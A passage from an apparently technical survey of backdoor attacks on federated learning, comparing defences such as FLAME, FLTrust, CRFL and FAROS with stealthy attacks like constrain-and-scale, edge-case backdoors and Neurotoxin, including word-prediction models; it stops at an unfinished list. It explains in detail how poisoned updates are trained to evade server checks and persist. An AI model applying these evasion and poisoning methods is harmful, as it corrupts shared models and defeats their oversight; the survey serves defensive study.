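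FLAME (2022) groups updates by the angles between them, discards those outside the main group, clips the rest to the median norm, and adds noise. Scaling an update changes its length but not its angle, so clipping limits scaled updates that the angle check misses. If the median benign deviation in the one-weight example is 0.2, FLAME clips the attacker's 30 to 0.2. The weight then moves by 0.002, and the attacker needs 150 updates instead of 30.

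Fenaux and colleagues looked for the smallest number of malicious clients, out of 20, that could break each rule on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Malicious clients | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% |

Multi-Metrics (2023) scores updates by two kinds of distance and by angle, then keeps the 30% that look most typical. For Krum, the attacker could see the benign updates and used them to find a model that Krum would accept. Real attackers can rarely see those updates, so the Krum figure is a worst case. With eight malicious clients, attack success was above 98% against every rule in the table.

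Fenaux and colleagues also point out a simpler flaw in Multi-Metrics. It does not verify the data-set sizes that clients report, so a malicious client that passes the check can replace the model by claiming an enormous data set instead of scaling its update.

### Held-out data and a trusted reference

The server can test each submitted model on held-out data. This can catch heavy scaling, because the server tests the scaled model, which may be a hundred times further from the global model than the original backdoored model is. The test is much less effective against an unscaled backdoored model, which performs well on ordinary inputs. A strict accuracy threshold would also exclude honest clients whose unusual data the server wants to learn from.

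FLTrust (2021) gives the server a small clean data set of its own. In each round the server trains on this data and compares the direction of its update with that of each client's update. It gives no weight to updates that point away from its own and rescales the others to the length of its own, so an attacker gains nothing by scaling. A backdoored update can still influence the model if it points in roughly the same direction as the server's.

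Researchers disagree about whether it is reasonable to require a clean data set. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*, say the requirement conflicts with the privacy purpose of federated learning and is hard to meet in practice. Fenaux and colleagues assume that the server has 2,000 clean images, fewer than the 2,400 an average client holds, and suggest getting them from public data, volunteers or one trusted client. That seems feasible for photographs, but a server may struggle to find private messages or medical records that resemble the clients' data.

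### When the server sees only the sum

All of these checks need individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random number. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel in the total but disguise each contribution. Systems use secure aggregation because an update can reveal information about the client's training data.

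In the one-weight example, the server would see only the sum of the ten deviations, 30 − 1.8 = 28.2. If the limit is 1 per client, ten honest clients cannot exceed 10 in total, so the server can tell that someone cheated but not who. Limiting the sum to 10 does not solve this, because an attacker could send 11.8 and bring the total to exactly 10. The weight would then rise by 0.10, ten times what a single clipped update could add, because the attacker has used the combined limit for all ten clients.

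In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues called combining secure aggregation with anomaly detection a difficult open problem. Cryptographers now have workable solutions for limits on an update's length. These use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client convince the server that its update satisfies a condition without revealing the update.

Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, describe a protocol with three rounds of messages per aggregation:

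1. Each client encrypts its update with its own key. It also proves that the encryption is correct and that the update's norm and largest entry are within set limits.
2. The server adds the encrypted updates from clients with valid proofs. The result is an encryption of the summed updates under the sum of the keys.
3. A small committee of clients, holding shares of the keys, helps the server recover the sum of the keys and nothing more. If a client sent the committee bad shares, a committee member can prove this and have the server exclude that client.

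Some older protocols, including RoFL and ACORN-detect, also check norms but abort when they detect cheating, so a malicious client can block training. ACORN-robust can continue after detecting cheating, but it needs 3 to 4.3 times as many rounds of messages as Armadillo, while Armadillo requires about 1.6 times as much computation from each client. Armadillo assumes that the server follows the protocol, and Ma and colleagues chose their test settings for at most 5% corrupted clients and 5% dropouts.

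In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), each client rescales its update to a standard length and submits cryptographic commitments to the rescaled entries and the original length. A commitment binds the client to a value without revealing it. In the basic version, the party combining the updates checks that each rescaled update has the standard length, but this check fails if that party colludes with a client. In an extension, the client proves the length instead. The design can also use signatures to stop a client from submitting several times in a round, because an attacker whose updates are clipped needs many submissions.

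These proofs let the server enforce norm limits again, but the limits keep their weaknesses. Ma and colleagues guarantee only that malicious clients cannot affect the sum except by misreporting within the permitted range. An attacker who sends the longest permitted update is within that range, so the count of 30 updates in the one-weight example still applies. A proof about length also doesn't give the server the distances and angles between updates that Krum and FLAME use.

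### Working on the combined model

A server that cannot see individual updates can still fine-tune the combined model on clean data, training it a little further to try to erase a backdoor. Fenaux and colleagues found that this removes weakly planted backdoors, but one malicious client in 20 could plant one strong enough to survive, with 87.5% attack success. The defender can fine-tune only so much before overwriting what the model learned from the clients.

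CRFL, short for certifiably robust federated learning (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021), aims for provable robustness. After each round, the server clips the norm of the entire global model and adds noise. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and labels each test input by a vote over their predictions.

For each input, CRFL calculates a radius. If the trigger changes the attackers' training examples by less than this radius, the vote provably gives the same label as it would have given without the attack. For R attackers who all behave alike, the formula simplifies to

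radius = (σ / (R K a)) × √(V / 2D)

Here σ is the amount of noise in the attack round, and K bounds how much a change in the data can change the training gradient. V grows with the winning label's lead in the vote, and D shrinks as more benign rounds follow the attack. The attackers' strength, a, is the product of their weight in the average, scaling factor, number of local training steps, learning rate and share of poisoned examples. A scaling factor of 100 therefore cuts the radius to a hundredth of its value for an unscaled attack.

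The conditions are strict:

- The training loss must be convex and smooth, which excludes ordinary neural networks. Xie and colleagues tested only logistic regression, on loan records, MNIST and EMNIST.
- All the attackers must strike together in a single round. Xie and colleagues say that the analysis can extend to repeated attacks.
- The calculation needs the number of attackers, their scaling factor and their share of poisoned data. A real server does not know these, so the certificate holds only for attacks no stronger than the one it assumes.
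- The value of K in the experiments covers changes to the input with the label left alone, while a backdoor attacker normally changes the label as well.

A certified label can also be wrong, since the proof shows only that the attack did not change it. More noise enlarges the radius but makes the model less accurate. CRFL is a first proof, but it offers no guarantee for the image and language models in the attacks described so far.

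### Defences in 2026

FAROS tries to separate malicious from benign updates by direction. The server first normalises the updates and then raises the size of every entry to a power φ. With φ = 2, entries of 0.1 and 0.5 become 0.01 and 0.25, so a fivefold difference becomes 25-fold and the dominant entries stand out. FAROS chooses a larger φ if the updates point in similar directions, where a backdoor may be subtle, and a smaller one if they are spread out:

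φ = 1 + (φ_max − 1) e^(−kD)

In this formula, D is the variance of the updates' angular distances from their average, φ_max is the largest permitted power, and k sets how quickly φ falls. The server then averages the group of updates that most resemble one another and keeps the clients whose updates are closest to that average. This assumes that most of the selected clients are honest.

Hu and colleagues tested FAROS with 200 clients, 20 of them selected per round. Against model replacement, they report these attack success rates:

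| Defence | CIFAR-10 | EMNIST digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 95.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 2.9% | 35.9% |
| Clipping with weak noise | 19.1% | 9.2% |
| Scope | 1.6% | 5.7% |
| FAROS | 0.5% | 1.8% |

Multi-Krum averages the several models that Krum ranks best. Scope is the 2025 method that FAROS extends. All four defences make a large difference against plain scaling, which supports the 2019 finding that clipping and weak noise work well on digits.

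These defenses do less well against constrain-and-scale, which trains the malicious model to look normal. On EMNIST, clipping with weak noise lowered the attack's success rate only from 53.2% to 51.5%. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum raised it from 13.9% to 26.8%, which fits the 2018 warning that Krum can help a careful attacker. FAROS kept it below 4% on both data sets.

FAROS's small lead over Scope is not reliable. The FAROS paper's text and tables disagree on several results. For Multi-Krum, for example, the table gives 26.8% and the text gives 46.8%. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, the gap against model replacement is smaller, with Scope at 0.71% and FAROS at 0.65%. Hu and colleagues also took their attacks and settings from the work on Scope, so they did not test an attacker who knows how FAROS works. Such an attacker would have a strong incentive to pass the direction check, because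 FAROS averages accepted updates at their original length.

FedBBA, a defence by Wehbi and colleagues, looks for outliers in each round and keeps a reputation score for each client across rounds, which affects how much that client's updates count. This addresses the attacker who sends modest updates over many rounds. Wehbi and colleagues report attack success of roughly 1.1% to 11% on traffic signs, compared with 23% to 76% for two rival defences.

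Fenaux and colleagues instead combine an outlier check with fine-tuning. The check easily detects large deviations and fine-tuning easily erases small ones, so the attacker needs a deviation of intermediate size. Their best three combinations withstood every attack they tried, including those with full knowledge of the benign updates. This was a harder test than the one used for FAROS, although the same team designed the attacks and the defence.

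FAROS, FedBBA and the outlier half of the combined defence all need access to individual updates, so a server that uses secure aggregation can't run them unmodified. It is limited to norm proofs and repairs to the combined model.

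## Stealth as a second training objective

A server that measures length will spot the scaled update in the one-weight example, but a server that measures only the angles between updates has no more reason to suspect it than the unscaled update. Stealth always depends on the check. An update is stealthy against a check if an honest client could plausibly have produced the measured value, though it may still look very odd on another measurement.

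An attacker who knows the check can include it in the training of the malicious model.

### The constrain-and-scale loss

A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows with its errors. In constrain-and-scale, Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the attacker a loss with two parts:

L_model = α L_class + (1 − α) L_ano

L_class is the ordinary classification loss. The attacker's training data mixes ordinary examples with backdoor examples, so L_class is low only if the model does well on both. L_ano measures how anomalous the model would look to the server. For example, if the server checks distance from the global model, L_ano can be that distance. The weight α (unrelated to the α of the Dirichlet split) sets the balance between the two losses, from only L_ano at α = 0 to only L_class at α = 1.

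The attacker starts from the global model, trains on this loss until the backdoor works, and then multiplies the update by a scaling factor, as in model replacement. The penalty makes the update less anomalous before scaling, but a large scaling factor can make the submitted model conspicuous again.

This method assumes that the attacker knows which check the server uses. This assumption favours the attacker, but it is standard in security research (Kerckhoffs's principle), because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once an attacker learns the secret.

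The attacker also needs a penalty that training can reduce. Distance works well because it changes smoothly with the weights, whereas a tiny change to a weight usually doesn't change a count of how many weights increased. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2023) uses such a count as one of its signals for this reason. Stealth can also be a hard constraint instead of a weighted term. In *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2021), the attacker gets as close as possible to a target model while still passing the server's rule.

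### The price of stealth

A toy version of the loss with a single weight x shows the trade-off. The attacker wants x to be near X, the backdoored value, and the check wants it near G, the global value:

α(x − X)² + (1 − α)(x − G)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives x = αX + (1 − α)G, a weighted average of the two. With G = 0.50 and X = 0.80:

| α | Trained weight x | Distance from G (what the server measures) | Distance from X (what the attacker gives up) |
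|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

At α = 0.7, the attacker looks 30% less anomalous and gets 70% of the way to the backdoor. With one weight, constrain-and-scale has the same effect as choosing a smaller scaling factor without the penalty. Scaling the constrained weight by 100 and scaling the unconstrained weight by 70 both give a submission of 21.50.

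A neural network differs from the toy example in two ways. As with partial replacement, a model 70% of the way to X may have the whole backdoor or none of it. A network also has millions of weights, and many combinations of them can produce the same backdoor, so the penalty can steer training towards one that barely changes what the check measures.

For example, suppose a backdoor works whenever the changes to 100 weights add up to 0.30. The attacker could raise one weight by 0.30 or all 100 by 0.003:

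| Signal | One weight raised by 0.30 | 100 weights raised by 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the update | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Sum of the absolute changes | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Number of weights raised | 1 | 100 |

Both updates plant the backdoor, but the spread-out one is a tenth as long. With the clipping limit of 1 from the earlier example, the attacker would need three malicious updates instead of 30. The sum of absolute changes is the same for both updates, so a server that measures only this sum can't distinguish them. The spread-out update would stand out more if the server counted changed weights.

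Defenders hope to make this trade-off as steep as possible. Krauß and Dmitrienko call this goal an "adversarial dilemma", in which the attacker can't fully satisfy both the attack objective and the detection objective.

Training for stealth can make a backdoor much less effective. In Hu and colleagues' runs without any defence, constrain-and-scale succeeded about a fifth as often as plain model replacement on CIFAR-10, and a little over half as often on EMNIST. Stealth may also reduce main-task accuracy. When Krauß and Dmitrienko made nine malicious clients out of 20 match the typical length of benign updates, the backdoor worked on 83.7% of triggered images, but main-task accuracy fell to 49.2%, compared with 63.6% when the server averaged only the benign models. The attack was stealthy against a length check, but a drop that large would alert anyone monitoring accuracy, which is a much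 simpler check.

### Train-and-scale

If the server only limits length, the attacker doesn't need a second loss term. In train-and-scale, it trains the backdoored model X without any penalty and then picks the largest scaling factor that keeps the update within the limit S:

γ = S / ‖X − G‖

Against a server that clips, this gains nothing over a larger factor. It helps against a server that rejects long updates outright.

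Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that train-and-scale works better than constrain-and-scale against checks that measure only the size of the weights. They attribute this to unconstrained training, which already puts the largest changes into the weights that matter most for the backdoor. The 100-weight example assumed that all weights matter equally, which is the most favourable case for spreading the change. In the researchers' word-prediction task, five malicious clients among 100 in a round could keep their updates within the normal range of lengths and still give the global model 50% backdoor accuracy.

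### Evading a check on direction

An appendix in the 2019 revision of the same paper evaluates checks based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two vectors at right angles.

Comparing the clients' updates with one another did not expose the attacker, because benign updates were almost at right angles to each other, with a variance of only 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, and the attacker's update was at right angles to them too. Such a comparison gives more evidence of an attack if several attackers submit similar updates.

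Comparing each submitted model with the previous global model worked better for the server. For example, if the global model has length 10 and an update has length 0.5 and points at right angles to it, the cosine between the new model and the old one is 0.999. Multiplying the update by 100 lowers the cosine to 0.20. (The appendix has scaling raise this cosine, which must be a slip, because the attacker's penalty is 1 − cosine and would then reward scaling.)

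With this penalty as L_ano, constrain-and-scale achieved higher backdoor accuracy than train-and-scale while keeping the submitted model close in direction to the global one. This is the paper's best evidence that the second loss term can be worth adding, but it covers only one backdoor, "pasta from Astoria is delicious", and one check, which the attacker knew in advance.

### Three stages of stealth in one experiment

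In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018, published at ICML 2019), Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues built a stealthy attack in three stages and compared the stages on two checks.

Their attacker wants the global model to misclassify one particular input. In the main experiment, the attacker wants it to label a Fashion-MNIST image of a sandal as a sneaker. This attack is narrower than the backdoors described so far because no trigger extends the error to other images. They measure success by the global model's confidence in the wrong label.

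Ten clients, one of them malicious, each hold an equal, random share of the 60,000 training images and take part in every round. The model is a small convolutional network that reaches 91.7% accuracy with centralised training. A second experiment uses the Adult Census data, more than 40,000 records from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. In this experiment, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one person.

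The server can make two checks:

- **Validation accuracy.** The server adds one client's update to the global model and tests the result on held-out data. It flags the update if accuracy is much lower than that of a model built from everyone else's updates. Bhagoji and colleagues set the margin at 10%.
- **Range of distances.** The server finds the smallest and largest distance from one client's update to any other update, and compares this range with the range among the other clients. If benign updates are between 2 and 3 apart, an update that is 5 to 6 away from the rest stands out. So does one that is only 1.5 to 1.8 away, which Krum would favour.

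(The printed formula for the accuracy check subtracts the two accuracies in the wrong order and would pass the worst models. The explanation and the results follow the sensible reading.)

In explicit boosting, the malicious client trains only on the mislabeled sandal and multiplies its update by ten to cancel its one-tenth weight in the average. The global model soon misclassified the sandal and still converged to good accuracy. But the malicious client's own model never came within 10% of the required validation accuracy, so the server would have flagged it in every round. The distances between the client's update and the others also followed a visibly different pattern.

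**Added stealth terms.** The client now minimises

λ L(chosen input) + L(own data) + ρ ‖δ − δ_prev‖

The loss on the chosen input trains the model to predict the wrong label, and λ boosts this term so that its effect survives averaging. The loss on the client's own data keeps ordinary accuracy up. The last term, weighted by ρ, penalises the distance between the malicious update δ and δ_prev, the benign clients' average update in the previous round. The attacker can't see the current round's updates, but it can work out the previous average, even under secure aggregation, by subtracting its own contribution from the change in the global model. With these terms, the malicious update passed the accuracy check in ten of 15 rounds.

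**Alternating minimisation** optimises the attack and stealth terms separately, because they compete at every training step when added into a single loss. The client takes a step towards the wrong label, boosts that step, and then takes several steps on the stealth terms alone, repeating the cycle until both losses are low. The malicious model's validation accuracy stayed close to that of the global model, and its distances overlapped with the benign ones. The exact detection rate is unclear because Bhagoji and colleagues give no count of flagged rounds for this version. It probably did very well, since they claim in the introduction that it avoids detection in "almost all rounds" and in the results section that it achieves "complete stealth".

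This table shows how much the extra stealth weakens the attack, measured by the global model's confidence that the sandal is a sneaker. In the columns marked "with forecast", the attacker assumes that the benign clients will move the model as they did in the previous round, and trains from the predicted position.

| Round | Boosting | Boosting, with forecast | Alternating | Alternating, with forecast |
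|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Alternating minimisation is slower, though it has nearly caught up by round four. The table contradicts the text's claim that it reaches high confidence from round two. A delay of a round or two hardly matters to an attacker who takes part in every round, but it could decide whether the attack succeeds if the attacker has only one chance.

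The stealth terms helped the main task, which makes sense because one of them is ordinary training. On the census data, boosting lowered ordinary accuracy from 84.8% to about 80%, while alternating minimisation kept it at 84% with a confidence of around 0.7 in the wrong label. Bhagoji and colleagues found a similar pattern when the attacker targeted ten Fashion-MNIST images at once. They report no flagging counts for the census data.

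The attack was less reliable with 100 clients, ten of them selected per round. In some rounds the misclassification did not occur because only benign clients had taken part. The malicious client also had a tenth as much data as before, which limited how far it could raise its validation accuracy.

Bhagoji and colleagues also compared the attacked and unattacked models using interpretability tools, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a model's decision. The highlighted images looked nearly the same for both models, even though the attacker had not trained against this check. The researchers judged the similarity by eye on a few examples, so it is weak evidence about what a systematic test of the combined model could find.

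### Boosting is not model replacement

The attacker's change to a weight has an ordinary part a, from training on correct examples, and a malicious part b. Model replacement multiplies both parts by a large factor γ and submits G + γ(a + b). Boosting multiplies only the malicious part and submits G + a + γb.

With a = 0.10, b = 0.20 and γ = 10, the update is 3.0 under replacement and 2.1 under boosting. After averaging over ten clients, these move the weight by 0.30 and 0.21. Under boosting, the attacker's ordinary training has a weight of one tenth, the same as every other client's. Under replacement it has full weight, and the other nine clients still add their own ordinary training. Early in training, when all clients are learning the same things, the global model would therefore take nearly twice its normal step.

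This may be why Bhagoji and colleagues call model replacement ineffective before convergence, although they cite no experiment for it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues maintain that it works in any round, but their own timing test favoured late attacks. They object in turn that boosting needs the attacker to take part in every round, and the 100-client runs partly support this objection. Bhagoji and colleagues also had a different goal, which was to cause the error while the model was still far from convergence.

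Bhagoji and colleagues also tested data poisoning, by adding 1,000 copies of the mislabelled sandal to the malicious client's training data and letting the client train normally. Without boosting, this did not change how the global model classified the sandal. Boosting the whole update damaged the global model, because it also scaled up the part of the update learned from ordinary data.

### Passing one check and failing another

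Bhagoji and colleagues also tested their attacks against Krum and the median, again with one malicious client in ten. Krum doesn't average, so the attacker needs much less boosting. Krum selected the alternating-minimisation update in 26 of 40 rounds, and the global model kept good accuracy. Krum selected the cruder, boosted update in 34 rounds, but that update ruined the model's ordinary accuracy.

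Against median aggregation, the crude attack, without any boosting, produced the wrong label with a confidence of nearly 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds, while alternating minimisation failed. Alternating minimisation had done better on the accuracy and distance checks, so neither attack is stealthier in general.

### Do diverse data make detection hopeless?

Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that anomaly detection cannot solve the problem in federated learning, even if secure aggregation did not hide the updates. Their argument has three premises:

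1. Honest clients with uneven data send widely scattered updates, and some of their models perform badly.
2. The server has to accept these updates, because the purpose of federated learning is to learn from unusual clients.
3. An attacker can build a working backdoor that stays within the scatter.

If all three hold, a check loose enough for honest clients is too loose to stop the attacker.

They have good evidence for the first two. In 100 rounds of CIFAR-10 training without an attack, starting from a global model with 91% accuracy, 28 of the 100 clients submitted at least one model with only 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. When they replaced averaging with the median in word prediction, accuracy dropped from 19.3% to 16.2%.

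The first result is a little less striking than it sounds, because each client took part about ten times, so the 28 clients may account for as few as 28 of roughly 1,000 submissions. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also blame the clients' high learning rate, which a server could lower.

The third premise is the weakest. Bagdasaryan and colleagues support it with tests of only length, accuracy and direction, but their conclusion covers every possible check. For that conclusion to hold, an attacker would have to stay within the scatter on every signal a server might measure, and on combinations of signals. The sandal attack also suggests that some of these signals are poor ones. Bhagoji and colleagues gave their clients evenly mixed data, which they considered harder for the attacker, and still got past the accuracy and distance checks, so diverse data can't explain why those checks failed.

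A server can respond by measuring a different property of the updates or by combining several measurements. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, point out that an angle check catches updates with an odd direction and a length check catches long ones, so neither covers both. Combining measurements does not guarantee detection, however, because Fenaux and colleagues later broke the Huang and Li defence, Multi-Metrics.

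Satisfying several checks makes the attacker's training harder. If the main loss is 10 and two penalties are 1 and 0.0001, training effectively ignores the smallest. Krauß and Dmitrienko therefore gave their attacker a loss that rescales every penalty to the same size. Against a defence with six signals, this attacker could match benign clients on length, direction and the largest and smallest weight changes. The backdoor then showed up in the variance of the weights and in the number of weights that had increased. In a few runs the attacker also matched the variance, but main-task accuracy fell sharply, and it never matched both the variance and the count.

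They also tested the case that should suit the attacker best, in which clients' data differ so much that some clients lack whole classes. Without a defence, the backdoor worked on 77.4% of triggered images. With the older defences, it worked on between 52.8% and 89.6%, and five of them did worse than no defence. The six-signal defence reduced the rate to 2.4%. This is a strong counterexample to the claim that diverse data defeat every check. However, the same team designed both the attack and the defence, and the model's main-task accuracy in this test was only about 37%.

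Later studies also found that uneven data weaken many existing defences. In *MARS* (2025), FLAME's combined defence score against one adaptive attack fell from 86% with nearly even data to about 30% with uneven data. *FedBAP* reports that most of the defences it was compared with also got worse as the data became less even. However, *MARS* found that one detector, FLDetector, did worse on even data.

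Newer defences keep attack success low on uneven data, so the open question is how many honest clients they reject (the false-positive rate). *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success below 2.1% and a false-positive rate below 10%, compared with a rate of 31–32% for the nearest defence of similar strength. *Coward* (2025), in which the server uses a watermark to test for backdoors, caught over 95% of malicious updates with a false-positive rate below 10.5%.

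*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) presents a defence, FedMAST, that held attack success to about 2% and kept main-task accuracy above 95%, but rejected 24–29% of honest updates. Most of these wrongly rejected updates came from the same few clients. FedMAST rejected 82–93% of the updates from the five data sets with the most false alarms, so the model learned almost nothing from them. This loss barely changes average accuracy, but these are the unusual clients that Bagdasaryan and colleagues said the server should learn from.

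Detection on diverse data is therefore possible against the attacks in these tests, but the second premise still matters because the server also excludes some honest clients. The tests also omit the strongest attackers. *Coward*'s results on uneven data come from a plain attack with a fixed pattern and no stealth objective. FedMAST was tested against attacks designed to evade checks on the update's direction and structure, but not against an attacker who trains directly against FedMAST's own signals.

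## Backdoors placed in rare inputs, little-used parameters and selected layers

After a malicious update passes the server's checks, later benign training can still erase the backdoor. Benign clients overwrite it unintentionally, because training on their own data changes some of the same weights.

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains why a backdoor can fade, using the example of one that depends on a single weight. If the ordinary task also uses that weight, any benign update may undo the attacker's change to it, so the backdoor becomes less likely to survive with every round.

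In the one-weight example, a successful attack raises the weight from 0.50 to 0.80. Suppose the backdoor works as long as the weight stays above 0.65, and benign training closes a fixed share of the gap to 0.50 each round. The backdoor then fails after 14 rounds if that share is 5%, and after 139 rounds if it is 0.5%.

An attacker can weaken this pull by choosing inputs that benign clients don't have, or weights that their training barely changes. Two other approaches, selecting particular layers and designing the trigger more carefully, have so far been shown mostly to help an update get past the server's defenses.

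### Rare inputs

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, proposed edge-case backdoors, which affect natural but very unusual inputs. A set of examples is a p-edge-case set if every input has a probability of at most p under the data distribution, for some small p above zero. They exclude p = 0 because inputs entirely outside the distribution are easier to detect.

CIFAR-10 has many pictures of aeroplanes but none of Southwest Airlines planes, so Wang and colleagues collected some and labelled them "truck". They also labelled 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s, and tweets praising the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. No benign client has these examples with the correct labels, so none trains against the backdoor directly.

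*Attack of the Tails* (2020) checked that the Swedish digits were rare by passing ordinary digits through a trained classifier and fitting a probability distribution to the outputs of its second-to-last layer. The Swedish digits had a much lower density under this distribution. But a reviewer pointed out in the published NeurIPS reviews that almost any images from outside the data set would get a similar result. The test shows that the digits are unusual, but it doesn't show that they are in the thin tail the definition describes.

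The simplest version of the attack only changes the training data. A stronger version uses projected gradient descent to stay within the server's norm limit. The attacker trains on a mix of ordinary and edge-case examples and, whenever its update exceeds the limit, shrinks it to the limit, as norm clipping would, and continues training. This repeated projection lets the attacker search for a working backdoor within the limit, whereas the server clips only once, after training. In a third version, the attacker also scales up the update, but only to the limit.

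Wang and colleagues tested these attacks on CIFAR-10 with 200 clients, ten per round, and an attacker in every tenth round. The two projected versions got past norm clipping, Multi-Krum, weak noise and RFA (a rule based on the geometric median). They tested only the unscaled projected version against Krum, which strengthened the attack by selecting the attacker's model and discarding the honest clients' models. The data-only version worked against clipping and RFA but not against Krum or Multi-Krum.

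They also gave some of the rare examples to honest clients, with correct labels. This weakened the attack on all five tasks, which supports the idea that rarity protects the backdoor. The attack remained fairly strong when honest clients held half of the examples.

Zhang and colleagues' measurements also suggest that backdoors on rarer inputs can last longer. They attacked a word-prediction model for 80 rounds with a standard method and counted the rounds until attack success fell below 50%. Backdoors on common phrases about nationality and skin colour lasted 44 and 78 rounds, while one on phrases about roads in particular places, some of them rare, lasted 124. After a 40-round attack, though, the skin-colour and road backdoors lasted 17 and 18 rounds, so rarity made almost no difference. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of images in 100 classes, the Southwest backdoor faded too slowly for them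 to measure its lifespan.

Defending against backdoors in rare inputs can harm honest clients who have such inputs. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, and the Krum defense never selected any of those clients. In another test, Krum rejected an honest client with 588 correctly labelled pictures of another airline's planes, and the global model classified those planes poorly.

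### Does backdoor robustness require adversarial robustness?

Wang and colleagues also argue that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples. Their proof turns a small change in an input into a small change in the weights.

Suppose a slight alteration makes a network read a particular 7 as a 1. The attacker wants new weights W′ that treat the unaltered 7 as the old weights W treat the altered one, and that leave ordinary inputs alone. At one layer of the network, this means

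W′x = Wx for every ordinary example

W′x = W(x + e) for every edge-case example

where x is what the layer receives for that example and e is the shift that the alteration causes there. If these equations have a solution, the network has a backdoor. According to the theorem, one exists with

‖W − W′‖ ≤ ε√m / ρ

Here ε is the maximum size of the alterations, m is the number of edge-case examples, and ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's activations, which has one row per example. This value is close to zero if some rows are nearly linear combinations of others.

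The argument needs three premises:

1. **Adversarial examples exist for the chosen inputs.** Each edge-case input must have a small alteration that produces the attacker's label. This is reasonable for ordinary neural networks.
2. **The activations are linearly independent at some layer.** No example's activations can be a combination of the others'. A layer that receives 512 numbers can meet this condition for at most 512 examples, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. One of the NeurIPS reviewers also doubted this premise, because activations in real networks tend to be highly correlated.
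3. **The attacker can install the new weights.** The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't cover averaging, clipping or client selection.

The linear-independence premise is the weakest mathematically. Even if it holds, the bound can be too loose to be informative. The theorem assumes that the original weight matrix has a norm of at most 1, but with ε = 0.1 and m = 100, the bound rises from 1 at ρ = 1 to 1,000 at ρ = 0.001.

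The installation premise matters more for the conclusion. If a server kept out every malicious update, its model would have no backdoor but could still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. So robustness to backdoors implies robustness to adversarial examples only if "robust to backdoors" means that no nearby set of weights contains a backdoor, which is a much stronger condition than a defender of federated learning needs.

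The proof gives better support for choosing rare inputs. It shows that the change to the weights must be at least the size of the shift divided by the distance between the edge-case activations and ordinary ones. If the shift is 0.1, a backdoor input at distance 2 needs a change of at least 0.05, while one at distance 0.1 needs a change of at least 1.

Checking whether a network mislabels any input is NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently in every case. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out detecting the backdoors that attackers actually build.

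The other result is that a backdoor can occupy a region of the input space so small that gradient-based searches will almost surely miss it. The proof sketch in the main text mistakenly makes the two networks differ whenever the average input value exceeds one half, which is true of half of all uniformly random inputs. A higher threshold, such as three quarters, would fix this. But as a reviewer noted, the result assumes uniformly distributed data, and real images are far from uniform.

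### Little-used parameters

Neurotoxin makes a backdoor on common inputs persist by placing it in weights that benign clients rarely change much. It relies on the observation that a small fraction of the weights accounts for most of the norm of a typical benign update.

The attacker finds the k% of weights that changed most in the global model during the previous round. It then trains on the backdoor examples but sets the gradient to zero for those weights, so only the others can change. This also works under secure aggregation, because the attacker needs only the global models that the server sends out.

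For example, suppose the backdoor works once the attacker has added 0.15 to a weight, and benign clients push against the change at a steady rate:

| Weight | Benign change per round | Rounds until the 0.15 is gone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1 |
| B | 0.10 | 2 |
| C | 0.01 | 15 |
| D | 0.01 | 15 |

A Neurotoxin attacker avoids A and B and puts the backdoor in C or D.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on Reddit word prediction with 8,000 clients, ten per round, and a server that clipped update norms. One malicious client took part in every round of the attack. The table shows how many benign rounds passed before attack success fell below 50%, with 5% of the weights off limits:

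| Trigger phrases | Standard, 40 attack rounds | Neurotoxin, 40 attack rounds | Standard, 100 attack rounds | Neurotoxin, 100 attack rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | 11 | 67 | 55 | 235 |
| Skin colours | 17 | 70 | 108 | 173 |
| Roads in named places | 18 | 54 | 159 | 173 |

Neurotoxin's backdoors lasted longer in every comparison, with gains ranging from 9% to sixfold. The gain was smaller when the attacker had more rounds, and smallest for the phrases that already lasted longest with the standard backdoor. It was largest on common inputs, as expected from how Neurotoxin works. With a trigger of one common word and 80 attack rounds, the standard backdoor lasted 32 rounds and Neurotoxin's lasted 122.

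Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls under 1% of devices, but the attacker in these tests is stronger than that. If the server selects ten devices at random each round, an attacker must control about 10% of all devices to average one selected device per round.

The curvature of the backdoor loss indicates how quickly the backdoor gets worse as the weights move. On CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin reduced the largest curvature from 899 to 210, and the backdoor lasted 405 rounds instead of 116. When the loss is flatter, the same amount of benign training does less damage to the backdoor.

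The method has limits:

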